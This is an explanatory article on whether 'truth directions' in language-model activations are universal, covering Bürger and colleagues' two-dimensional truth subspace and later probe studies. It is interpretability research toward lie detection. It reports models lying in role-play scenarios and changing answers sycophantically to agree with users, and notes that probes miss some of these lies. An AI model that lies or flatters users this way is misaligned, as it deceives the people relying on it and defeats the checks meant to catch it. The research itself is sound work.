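# Lennart Bürger's claim that truth directions are universal across language models

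## What "universal" means in the claim

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity along which true statements separate from false ones. Large language models (LLMs) turn text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before they produce a word, and several research groups have searched those numbers for a trace of whether a statement is true. One motive is lie detection, since a developer could compare such a trace with what the model writes. In *Truth is Universal*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported that true and false statements separate along two directions rather than one, and that the same arrangement appears in several models.

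Bürger and his coauthors describe this two-dimensional representation of truth as "remarkably universal, appearing in LLMs from different model families and of various sizes". A reader who knows only the title will probably take "universal" too broadly, because researchers can test how widely a truth direction applies in several different ways.

### From a sentence to a direction

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to these numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. In LLaMA3-8B, the Meta model that Bürger and colleagues focus on, the vector has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

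The researchers feed the model one statement at a time and record the activation vector of the last token, which is always a full stop. One of their 1,496 statements about cities is "The city of Bhopal is in India." They use the last token because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that models hold information about the truth of a statement there. They use the layer where the activations of true and false statements differ most relative to the scatter within each group, which is layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B.

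Given enough activation vectors labeled true or false, one can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation vector. A linear probe measures how far each vector extends along one direction and labels the statement true if the result exceeds a cut-off.

Researchers usually judge the direction by itself using the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the direction ranks every pair backwards. A probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many statements if its cut-off is wrong. When Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on the cities statements, the AUROC was 1.0, but the classifier got about 200 statements wrong. All of them were false statements that it labelled true, because the cut-off, which came from other topics, was too low.

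A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. "The city of Bhopal is not in India." is the negation of the example above, and it is false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements only, with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data. The two-dimensional structure is an alternative explanation for that failure.

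### One equation for four kinds of statement

Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation vector *a* of a statement like this:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the mean of all activation vectors in the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The mean captures what a dataset's statements have in common, such as the subject of cities, the fixed template and, in the negated version, the word "not". The term τ t_G shifts the vector along t_G, the general truth direction, if the statement is true and the opposite way if it is false, whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The term τ p t_P also depends on truth, but its sign flips for negated statements, so t_P, the polarity-sensitive truth direction, points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false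 among negated ones.

Four sentences about Bhopal cover all the combinations. The negated dataset has its own mean, written μ′.

| Statement | τ | p | Approximate vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India. | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
| The city of Bhopal is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
| The city of Bhopal is not in India. | −1 | −1 | μ′ − t_G + t_P |
| The city of Bhopal is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | μ′ + t_G − t_P |

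The step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) in the affirmative rows and 2(t_G − t_P) in the negated rows. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will therefore learn a direction close to t_G + t_P. How well this direction works on negated statements depends on the inner product (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P), which equals |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two vectors are about equally long, this is near zero, and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. The measured AUROC of t_P alone is consistent with this, since it is close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

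The researchers find t_G and t_P by ordinary least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each topic. They choose the two vectors that minimise the squared distance between the real activation vectors and the approximations. When true and false statements are also balanced, t_G is (d_A + d_N)/2 and t_P is (d_A − d_N)/2, where d_A is the step from the dataset mean to the average true affirmative statement and d_N is the same step for negated statements.

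Any two steps can be rewritten in this way, so the equation by itself proves very little. The empirical findings are that the steps stay roughly the same from topic to topic and that d_N is not just the opposite of d_A. If it were, t_G would be zero. The researchers therefore learn the directions from all topics but one and measure the AUROC on the topic they left out.

The plane that t_G and t_P span is the truth subspace of that model at that layer. One direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones would describe the same plane, but Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because some statements fit neither category inside the model. For example, numerical comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P. The two leading components of the truth-related variation, which nearly coincide with t_G and t_P, account for only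 about 10% of the variance in the raw activation vectors.

### Where the word comes from

In the October 2024 revision of their paper, Bürger and colleagues cite *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image-recognition networks, for the word "universal". Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the last one universality. To them, a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, and a universal feature is one that reliably forms in different models.

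Their main example is the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four vision models with different designs. They identified the detectors by looking inside each network, and did not move a detector from one network to another. The phrase "and tasks" refers to what the networks learned from, not to one feature in one network working for many purposes. Olah and colleagues saw a couple of low-level features form both in networks trained on the image collection ImageNet and in networks trained on another, Places365.

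They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. Better evidence, they said, would require characterising a feature and then showing that the same feature, rather than one that merely correlates with it, forms in many models. For example, a fur texture detector and a dog body detector will often respond to the same pictures even though they detect different things.

The truth subspace does not quite meet that standard. Under a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether t_G is an elementary feature of the model or a mixture of several others. One of the paper's authors replied that they could not rule out a mixture, since they cannot test every possible change in the data. The paper can therefore establish that each model contains a plane that behaves similarly under the same tests, but not whether those planes are made up of the same features.

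### Recurrence, generalisation and transfer

"Universal" could mean that researchers find the same kind of structure in every model when they fit the directions separately in each one, using labelled statements. It could mean that a direction learned from some statements also works on other topics, statement types, prompts or tasks in the same model. Or it could mean that a probe trained on one model works on another without new labels.

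When applied to model families, "universal" means that the pattern recurs across them. Bürger and colleagues repeat the whole procedure for each of five further models. They look for the layer with the widest separation (layer 14 in LLaMA2-13B-chat, for example, instead of layer 12), extract new activation vectors, fit a new t_G and t_P, and draw the same plots. On their conference slides, they write that the representation "can be found in multiple LLMs" and draw an arrow from this to the word "universal". One of them explained the claim in the same terms in a comment under *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a forum post that also uses "universal" for a pattern observed in many models.

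Bürger and colleagues made their wording a little more careful between versions of the paper. In July 2024 they wrote that "the same structure" appears in three other models. By October they had five, and wrote of "a similar two-dimensional truth subspace", a phrase that suits the evidence better. Their analysis shows that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, so in their discussion of limitations they claim universality only for those two and allow that further structures might differ between LLMs.

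Bürger and colleagues argue for generalisation within a model under a separate heading in their list of contributions. The evidence comes from topics the probe was not trained on, sentences with "and" and "or", German translations, and role-play scenarios in which the model itself lies. In an earlier abstract, still on the conference site, they call one truth direction "general" because it holds for a wide variety of statements, and the finding "universal" because it holds for various LLMs.

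The evidence for the two claims overlaps. When Bürger and colleagues check a new model, they test, among other things, whether its t_G works on a topic they left out. What recurs from model to model is thus partly a pattern of generalisation, at least over simple factual statements. But a direction could work on left-out topics in every model and still fail on harder material in every model. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) report something of this kind in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. In both models they tested, a direction learned from single statements did poorly on longer conversations in which the falsehood came early. This is evidence against broad generalisation, but not against recurrence across models.

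Some confusion is understandable, because other researchers use "universal" for generalisation within a single model. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, for example, write of a universal truth direction in "the activation space of the model" and ask how well it generalises across conversational formats.

The clearest case is *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month as the first version of Bürger's paper. A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false, at right angles to its direction. Liu and colleagues tested whether one such boundary could work for many tasks. A probe trained only on one question set, TruthfulQA, reached 82% accuracy on new questions from that set but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then collected 49 datasets from 17 kinds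 of task, trained on some kinds and tested on others, and reached roughly 70%. They ran most of this on one model, LLaMA2-7b-chat, and repeated experiments on two more, but they single out the result on unseen tasks as the sign of a universal hyperplane. A hyperplane could therefore be universal in their sense even if it existed in only one model.

Transfer between models is the one property that Bürger and colleagues do not test, since they never apply a direction from one model to the activation vectors of another. They suggest that their finding supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, which both propose that the representations in advanced AI models are converging. But their evidence is that similar structure recurs in different models, and recurrence does not imply transfer. Suppose that someone applied the same arbitrary rotation to every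 activation vector in a model. Fitting t_G and t_P again would produce a plane rotated in the same way, with identical AUROC values. The original t_G, however, could point almost anywhere relative to the new one, and might do no better than chance on the rotated vectors. Two separately trained models may differ by at least that much, and their activation vectors may not even have the same number of entries.

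## The six models tested in 2024

Bürger and colleagues tested six models from three developers. Five are chat models, which their developers trained to follow instructions after the initial training on text. The sixth is the LLaMA3-8B base model, from which Meta made LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the chat model that Bürger and colleagues focus on.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Type | Entries per activation vector | Layers | Layer used | Relative depth |
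|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Meta | 8 | chat | 4,096 | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Meta | 8 | base | 4,096 | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | Meta | 13 | chat | 5,120 | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Mistral AI | 7 | chat | 4,096 | 32 | 13 | 41% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | Google | 7 | chat | 3,072 | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Gemma-2-27B-Instruct | Google | 27 | chat | 4,608 | 46 | 20 | 43% |

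In a forum summary of July 2024, Bürger and colleagues named only four of these, without Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

### Choosing a layer

The researchers choose the layer where the activations for true and false statements are most widely separated. For each entry of the activation vector, they divide the between-class variance (how far apart the averages for true and false statements are) by the within-class variance (how much the values scatter around those averages). They then average this ratio over all the entries and pick the layer with the highest result, which for Gemma-2-27B is "approximately" layer 20.

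In five of the models, the chosen layer lies between 35% and 43% of the way through the network. In Gemma-7B, the outlier, it lies 57% of the way through. Bürger and colleagues make no claim about relative depth, and six models are too few to support one.

The rule uses labelled statements to select the layer where true and false statements are easiest to tell apart. That is reasonable for testing whether a structure exists, but it limits the evidence to one favourable layer per model, and other researchers later found that results depend on the layer.

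### The statements and the held-out topics

All six models receive the same 3,167 affirmative statements and their negations. The statements cover six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish words and their English meanings, the symbols of chemical elements, the classes of animals, the countries where inventors lived, and assorted scientific facts. All but the scientific facts follow a fixed template.

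The researchers then built harder variants. They joined pairs of statements with "and", choosing each statement to be true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of the combined statements are true. They made a similar set with "or". They also used a translation program to translate the first 50 statements of each topic, and their negations, into German, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked the translations.

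In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, t_G has an AUROC close to 1 on topics held out of training, for both affirmative and negated statements. These values are averages over ten runs with different random subsets of the training data. For statements pooled from all topics, the AUROC is 0.98.

Logistic regression, trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements, finds a direction that separates true from false about as well as t_G does. The researchers' classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), combines t_G with a direction that distinguishes negated statements from affirmative ones. It correctly classifies 93.9% of statements on held-out topics, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression. The good results on new topics therefore come mainly from including negated statements in the training data, not from how t_G is fitted.

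In another test, the researchers removed the part of each training vector that lies in the two-dimensional truth subspace and trained a new direction on the rest. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the new direction still separates true from false statements about cities, but it fails on other topics. The model evidently holds information that correlates with truth only for cities. If the training data also include "and" statements, however, the new direction works on "and" and "or" statements about other topics. This hints at some further shared structure. The researchers consider it minor, because training on affirmative and negated statements already gives a direction that handles "and" and "or" well.

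### Counting the dimensions

The claim that the structure has two dimensions is based largely on principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. Before applying it, Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's mean from its activation vectors, which removes differences in topic and sentence form. They then average the vectors for the true statements in each dataset, and separately those for the false ones, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth.

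For affirmative statements alone, the first component explains about 60% of the variance in these averages. With negated statements added, the first two components together explain more than 60%, compared with 10% in the raw activation vectors, and no later component stands out. Adding German statements and statements with "and" or "or" does not change this.

The 60% needs some care. Six topics, two polarities and two truth values give 24 averaged vectors, but only half of them carry independent information. Once the researchers have subtracted the mean of a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, the two averages must sum to zero:

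average(true) + average(false) = 0, so average(false) = −average(true).

The 24 vectors are therefore 12 mirrored pairs, which can span at most 12 dimensions. If the 12 independent vectors had equal length and were all at right angles, any two components would explain 2/12, or about 17%, of the variance. The measured figure is well above that, so the truth-related differences do align across topics. But that figure describes 12 averages, most of them from rigid templates, and up to 40% of the variance among them lies outside the plane. At least some of that remainder is probably the topic-specific information that survived in the cities test.

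The researchers also checked that the components match their fitted directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It is 0.98 between the first component and t_G and 0.97 between the second component and t_P, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in size. Both methods use the same kind of averages, so the match is not an independent confirmation. With balanced data, t_G is the mean of the 12 average vectors for true statements. The cosines do rule out the possibility that some large difference between topics, rather than truth and polarity, dominates the components.

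### How similar the six models are

Bürger and colleagues give the same set of plots for each of the other five models: the layer curve, the statements projected onto the plane, the AUROC values, the principal components, the test with the plane removed, and the accuracy of four classifiers, including on German statements. When they call the subspaces "similar", they mean that these plots show the same general pattern, since they do not measure how alike the six planes are.

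Gemma-7B fits the pattern less well. Bürger and colleagues write that for this model "much higher classification accuracies would be possible" using t_P in addition to t_G, but their classifier measures truth along t_G alone.

A classifier that ignores t_P separates true from false affirmative statements less well than it could. Suppose, for simplicity, that t_G and t_P are equally long and at right angles, and that the scatter is the same in every direction. The averages of true and false affirmative statements are then 2|t_G| apart along t_G and 2√2|t_G| apart along t_G + t_P, which is 41% further with no more scatter. The longer t_P is relative to t_G, the larger the loss. But t_G + t_P fails on negated statements, so the classifier would have to determine the polarity first, then use t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones.

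The plane recurs in Gemma-7B, but the single direction meant to work for both affirmative and negated statements is less reliable there. That weakness would matter more to a developer building a lie detector than the plane's recurrence. The researchers list as a limitation that TTPD uses only one of the two truth dimensions, and suggest that a non-linear classifier might do better.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B both have their widest separation at layer 12, and the plane appears in both. In this model, then, training on text was enough to produce the structure without instruction training. The six models include no second pair to check whether this holds elsewhere.

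### Could the wording of the statements explain it?

All six models were given the same sentences. If the true and false statements also differed in wording, that difference in the datasets might by itself produce the same separation in every model.

Garg (2026) tested this objection in *How High Is 0.6?* against the earlier probes of Marks and Tegmark, whose city and translation statements Bürger and colleagues reuse. Garg trained classifiers only on short runs of words and letters from each statement, without a language model. If such a classifier does well, a probe's success on the same data proves little.

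These classifiers got 46% of the cities statements right and 45% of the negated cities statements, where guessing gives 50%. They reached 65% on the Spanish translations, with a wide margin of error (52% to 76%), and 49% on the negated translations. Wording is thus of very little help in predicting whether these statements are true. For comparisons of numbers, however, wording alone gave 99% accuracy on "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" statements.

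Transfer from one dataset to another is a harder test, because wording cues rarely carry over. After training on cities and negated cities, Garg's wording classifier scored 50% on negated translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% in LLaMA2-13B and 99% in LLaMA2-70B on the same task.

These results make the wording explanation unlikely for two of the six topics. Garg did not examine the other four (elements, animals, inventors and scientific facts) or test t_G itself. The high scores on number comparisons are less of a problem for Bürger's work than they may seem, because TTPD classified those statements with 98% and 99% accuracy after training only on the six topics. It therefore could not have learned the verbal cues that Garg's classifiers picked up.

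A subtler version of the objection is that a model could represent which words belong together, such as "Bhopal" and "India", without representing whether a sentence is true. Garg's classifiers cannot test for this, since they contain no information from outside the training statements. In the equation for the activation vectors, t_P is multiplied by the product τp, which is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Word association alone could therefore produce t_P, but not t_G, which requires the model to combine the association with the negation. This makes t_G better evidence than t_P that the models represent something like truth.

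### Lies in role-play

The tests described so far used statements from the researchers. Bürger and colleagues also tested one model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on its own lies. They gave it 26 role-play scenarios, each in two versions, one with a reason to lie and one without. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs.

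They generated four replies to each version, 208 in all, and Bürger sorted them by hand. TTPD, trained only on the simple factual statements, correctly classified 94% of the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Much of the gap comes from the directions themselves, with an AUROC of about 1.00 for t_G and 0.86 for logistic regression. This advantage for t_G did not appear on held-out topics.

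The headline figure covers only half of the replies. The other 104 were ambiguous, irrelevant or too unclear to sort, and TTPD was right only 59% of the time on the 18 ambiguous lies. The researchers also worried that TTPD might detect the reason to lie rather than the lie itself, so they tested it on replies where the model had a reason to lie but answered honestly. It classified 82% of these correctly on average, but there were only six such replies, and the researchers advise caution.

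The role-play test is important to the argument about what t_G is. The author who conceded on the forum that t_G might be a mixture of other features also said that the role-play scenarios differed particularly widely from the training data. He agreed that many more such tests would be needed. The scenarios involved only one model, so this evidence for t_G has not been shown to hold in others.

### The limits of the sample

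The six models are fewer than six independent cases because LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was built from the LLaMA3-8B base model, which was also tested. Of the five separately pretrained networks, two come from Meta and two from Google. The models range from 7 to 27 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the findings apply to larger models or to multimodal ones, which take in images or sound as well as text.

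They also leave open whether the models use the plane, since a probe can detect information that has no effect on what a model writes. Testing this would require changing the activation vectors along t_G or t_P while the model runs and observing its output, which the researchers name as future work.

Two is only the minimum number of dimensions, and Bürger and colleagues add that any further structures might not be linear. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines small language models and describes the number of dimensions as dependent on knowledge. If that is right, models with different knowledge could differ in their number of dimensions, which the 2024 paper found to be the same in all six.

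## Later tests with other models, layers, prompts and tasks

Bürger and colleagues examined each model at one favourable layer, with bare statements and no instructions. Other researchers have since varied the model, the layer, the prompt and the task. A probe trained on one kind of statement can fail on another even in a model with a working t_G, but several of these researchers found such failures and took them as evidence against a universal truth direction.

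### From affirmative to negated statements

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether all language models have a truth direction that stays the same when a statement is negated. They tested eight Llama models on the six topics from Bürger's work, with minor corrections, and chose a layer for each model by the same variance ratio. For each topic, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as passed if the AUROC was above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

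| Model (base / chat) | Layer (base / chat) | Topics passed out of six (base / chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 / 13 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 / 13 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 / 13 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 / 33 | 5 / 6 |

A ninth model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, passed four topics. In the stronger models, the four kinds of probe that Bao and colleagues used gave similar results. They concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann had reported was due to the model rather than the probe.

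How well a probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones depends on the inner product of the true-minus-false differences for the two kinds of statement, which is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If true and false statements have similar scatter, the probe will do better than chance on negated statements only when t_G is longer than t_P. Otherwise it will fail, even if t_G perfectly separates true from false statements of both kinds.

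The test therefore shows which of the two directions is stronger, not whether t_G exists. LLaMA2-13B-chat, for example, failed the test on two topics, but it is one of the six models in which Bürger and colleagues found the truth subspace, at almost the same layer.

A safer reading of the table is that t_G grows relative to t_P as models become more capable. Bao and colleagues give a similar reason for leaving out Bürger's classifier, TTPD. They argue that the affirmative and general directions are more closely aligned in more capable models, so separating them brings little benefit. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between t_G and the affirmative direction, t_G + t_P, is 0.71 when t_G and t_P are equally long, and approaches 1 as t_P shrinks.

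Besides its score of zero, another result suggests that Llama-2-7B lacks a strong t_G. At every layer, true and false statements were only weakly separated on all topics except Spanish translations, and a strong t_G should have increased the separation on the other topics too. However, the ratio used to measure separation is an average over all entries of the activation vector, so a direction that accounts for little of the total variance could still go undetected.

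Another experiment supports the link with capability more directly. The researchers trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together, which largely cancels t_P, and tested them on statements with "and" and "or". The probes again did better on more capable models. But the main series of models comes from one developer, and its most capable models are also newer and larger, so the results don't establish whether capability, age or size explains the difference.

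Bao and colleagues also checked whether probes could separate true from false statements in a model that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the four probes on statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes' success on the trained model therefore comes from what the model learned in training, not from the probes' flexibility. This control covers one topic in one model, and it cannot show whether the model learned truth or something that correlates with it.

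### Layer by layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four chat models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They focused on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close successor to Bürger's main model that has the same number of layers.

In that model, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities is almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC is close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it ranks false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it begins to work on both kinds of statement.

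To explain this, Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance that t_G and t_P each explain. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling.

These figures fit the inner product well. A direction's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its squared length, so at layer 7 the sign of |t_G|² − |t_P|² is that of 0.1 − 0.38, which is negative. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between the affirmative and negated differences is about

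(0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58.

A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore rank negated ones backwards, and it does. At layer 12, the same calculation gives 0, so the probe should be near chance, and above that layer it should start to succeed. The calculation is approximate, since it also assumes that the shares apply to statements about cities in particular.

The balance between the two directions at layer 12 may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B passed only four of six topics in the test by Bao and colleagues, who used layer 12 for the base model and layer 13 for the chat model. When the two directions are about equally strong, small differences between topics determine which ones pass. The same model might have passed more topics a few layers later. Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model, so they cannot tell whether t_G becomes dominant at a later layer or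 never does, either in this model or in Llama-2-7B.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is not universal and probably marks a transition between the model's earlier and later layers. They also describe the early probes as mainly capturing the polarity of a sentence. That description is not quite right, because t_P tracks whether, for example, the city and the country belong together, not whether the sentence contains "not". A more precise reading is that the early layers represent this match more strongly than truth, and the model later combines it with the word "not".

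This weakens the claim that truth has two dimensions more than the claim that there is a general truth direction. For simple facts, t_G persists through the transition and becomes stronger, while t_P fades. If other models go through the same stage, the plane could still appear in all of them, but only at certain depths. A lie detector for simple factual statements would probably work better a few layers later than where Bürger looked.

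There is less evidence that the transition itself is universal. In their appendix, Poulis and colleagues plot how the probe trained on cities performs at each layer of the other three models, but they do not split the variance between t_G and t_P. They report strong transfer among simple, negated and combined statements about cities in all four models, which suggests that t_G comes to dominate in each. But in Gemma-7B, one of Bürger's six models, t_P was still useful for classification at a greater relative depth than the layer where t_G had overtaken it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The timing of the transition evidently varies between models, if they all have one.

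### Asking the model to judge

Bürger presented statements without a question. Poulis and colleagues compared that format with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe on each format and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions. For simple, negated and combined facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. However, probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

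When a model is asked to judge a statement, much of the change in the truth direction seems to come from taking the activation vector at a point where the model is about to answer, instead of at the end of the statement. In control experiments, when the researchers kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction was closely aligned with the original one. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a meaningless phrase of the same length, the similarity to the original direction was again low in most layers, though not as low as with a real question.

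The researchers also tested the old probes on the new activations, which matters because a probe can work despite a low cosine. Performance fell sharply at only some layers for simple and negated facts, but was much worse throughout for statements that involve counting. A developer who trains a probe on bare statements therefore cannot assume that it will work when the model is answering questions.

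Instructions also improved transfer in some cases. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting statements.

### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by writing statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." With two cities, a model can check whether both are in France, but with five it has to keep count of how many are.

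A probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain information about whether the longer statements are true, but the first probe misses most of it. Performance fell when the list grew from two cities to three, even for probes trained on three-city lists, and adding a fourth and a fifth city made little further difference. All four models showed the same general pattern.

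Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and even worse on sums with three. Truth also became readable later in the network than it did for simple facts. At layer 12, where simple facts are easy to classify, a probe trained and tested on one-operation sums scored only about 0.65.

The fall from almost perfect scores on two cities to 0.82 on five may mean that the model has not computed the count by the end of the sentence, in which case no truth direction could help. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' own answers, so they cannot rule this out. The gap between 0.82 and 0.57 is better evidence against a general direction, because the information was present. However, the longer statements differ in length as well as difficulty, and the failed probe was trained on only one narrow kind of statement, whereas Bürger's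 t_G comes from affirmative and negated statements on six topics.

### Different tasks, different directions?

The broadest negative claim comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three chat models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict which were correct.

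Detecting errors in a model's own answers is a different problem from Bürger's. A model given the sentence "The city of Bhopal is in Japan." may well represent it as false, but a model that answers a question wrongly may have no better answer available. A probe on such answers could be detecting the model's uncertainty or the difficulty of the question, and there is no obvious reason for these to look the same in biology and arithmetic.

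Most of the probes transferred poorly, but those trained on the three datasets that mainly require recalling facts transferred well to one another. Azizian and colleagues describe most pairs of directions as nearly orthogonal, by which they mean a cosine below 0.5. Random directions in such large spaces have cosines of about 0.02, so a value of 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained.

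Their better evidence is that a probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more complex classifier did not help. Bao and colleagues had more success in the other direction, from statements to answers. Their probes, trained only on simple statements, judged question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, keeping only the answers that such a probe accepted raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, though more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

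### Can a general direction coexist with specific ones?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results by proposing that a model contains truth directions of varying generality, some of which work in almost every domain and others in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail in other domains even though a more general direction exists. A small-scale example is that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

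Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than any of Bürger's models. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. The ordinary cosine between two probes can be misleading, however. It was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including definitions and empirical facts, even though a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The activation vectors have 8,192 entries but vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions, and differences between probes along the other directions lower the cosine without affecting classification. A cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The near-orthogonal probes that Poulis and colleagues found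 under different prompts are therefore only weak evidence against a shared truth direction until someone tests whether they transfer.

The probes performed near chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of around 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Ying and colleagues count this as sycophantic lying, though some cases may be honest changes of mind, since the model switched more often when it was less confident. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on that test, so the near-chance result suggests that the prompt disrupted the direction rather than just reversing the labels.

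When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lie, it did well on all of them. They take this as proof that a general direction exists. In a geometric sense it is, but such a direction can exist even when the tasks have nothing in common. If several tasks have truth directions w₁, w₂ and so on, all at right angles, and w is their sum, then w · w₁ = |w₁|², which is positive, and the same is true of every other task. The sum therefore points from false to true in all of them. Azizian and colleagues found something similar when a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

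A probe's success on material left out of its training is much harder to explain in this way. There is good evidence of this kind for a direction shared across many kinds of factual statement, but much less for one that also covers sycophancy or the correctness of a model's own answers. A developer could add known kinds of lie to the training data, but the probe might still miss a new kind.

Post-training may make it harder for probes trained on other kinds of statements to detect sycophantic lies. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on factual and other statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Two pairs of Qwen models also had a gap between base and chat versions, but the corresponding change in the probe directions appeared only under a different probe setting. Bürger found the plane in both models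 of a single base and chat pair, but the comparison involved only simple statements, so it could not have revealed such a difference.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether truth directions affect what a model writes, which Bürger had left to future work. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones when added, while the general direction slightly reduced it. But they fitted the general direction to a mixture that included sycophancy, so Bürger's t_G might behave differently.

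## Whether one model's truth direction works in another

A truth direction can recur in two models without transferring from one to the other, as a small example in two dimensions shows.

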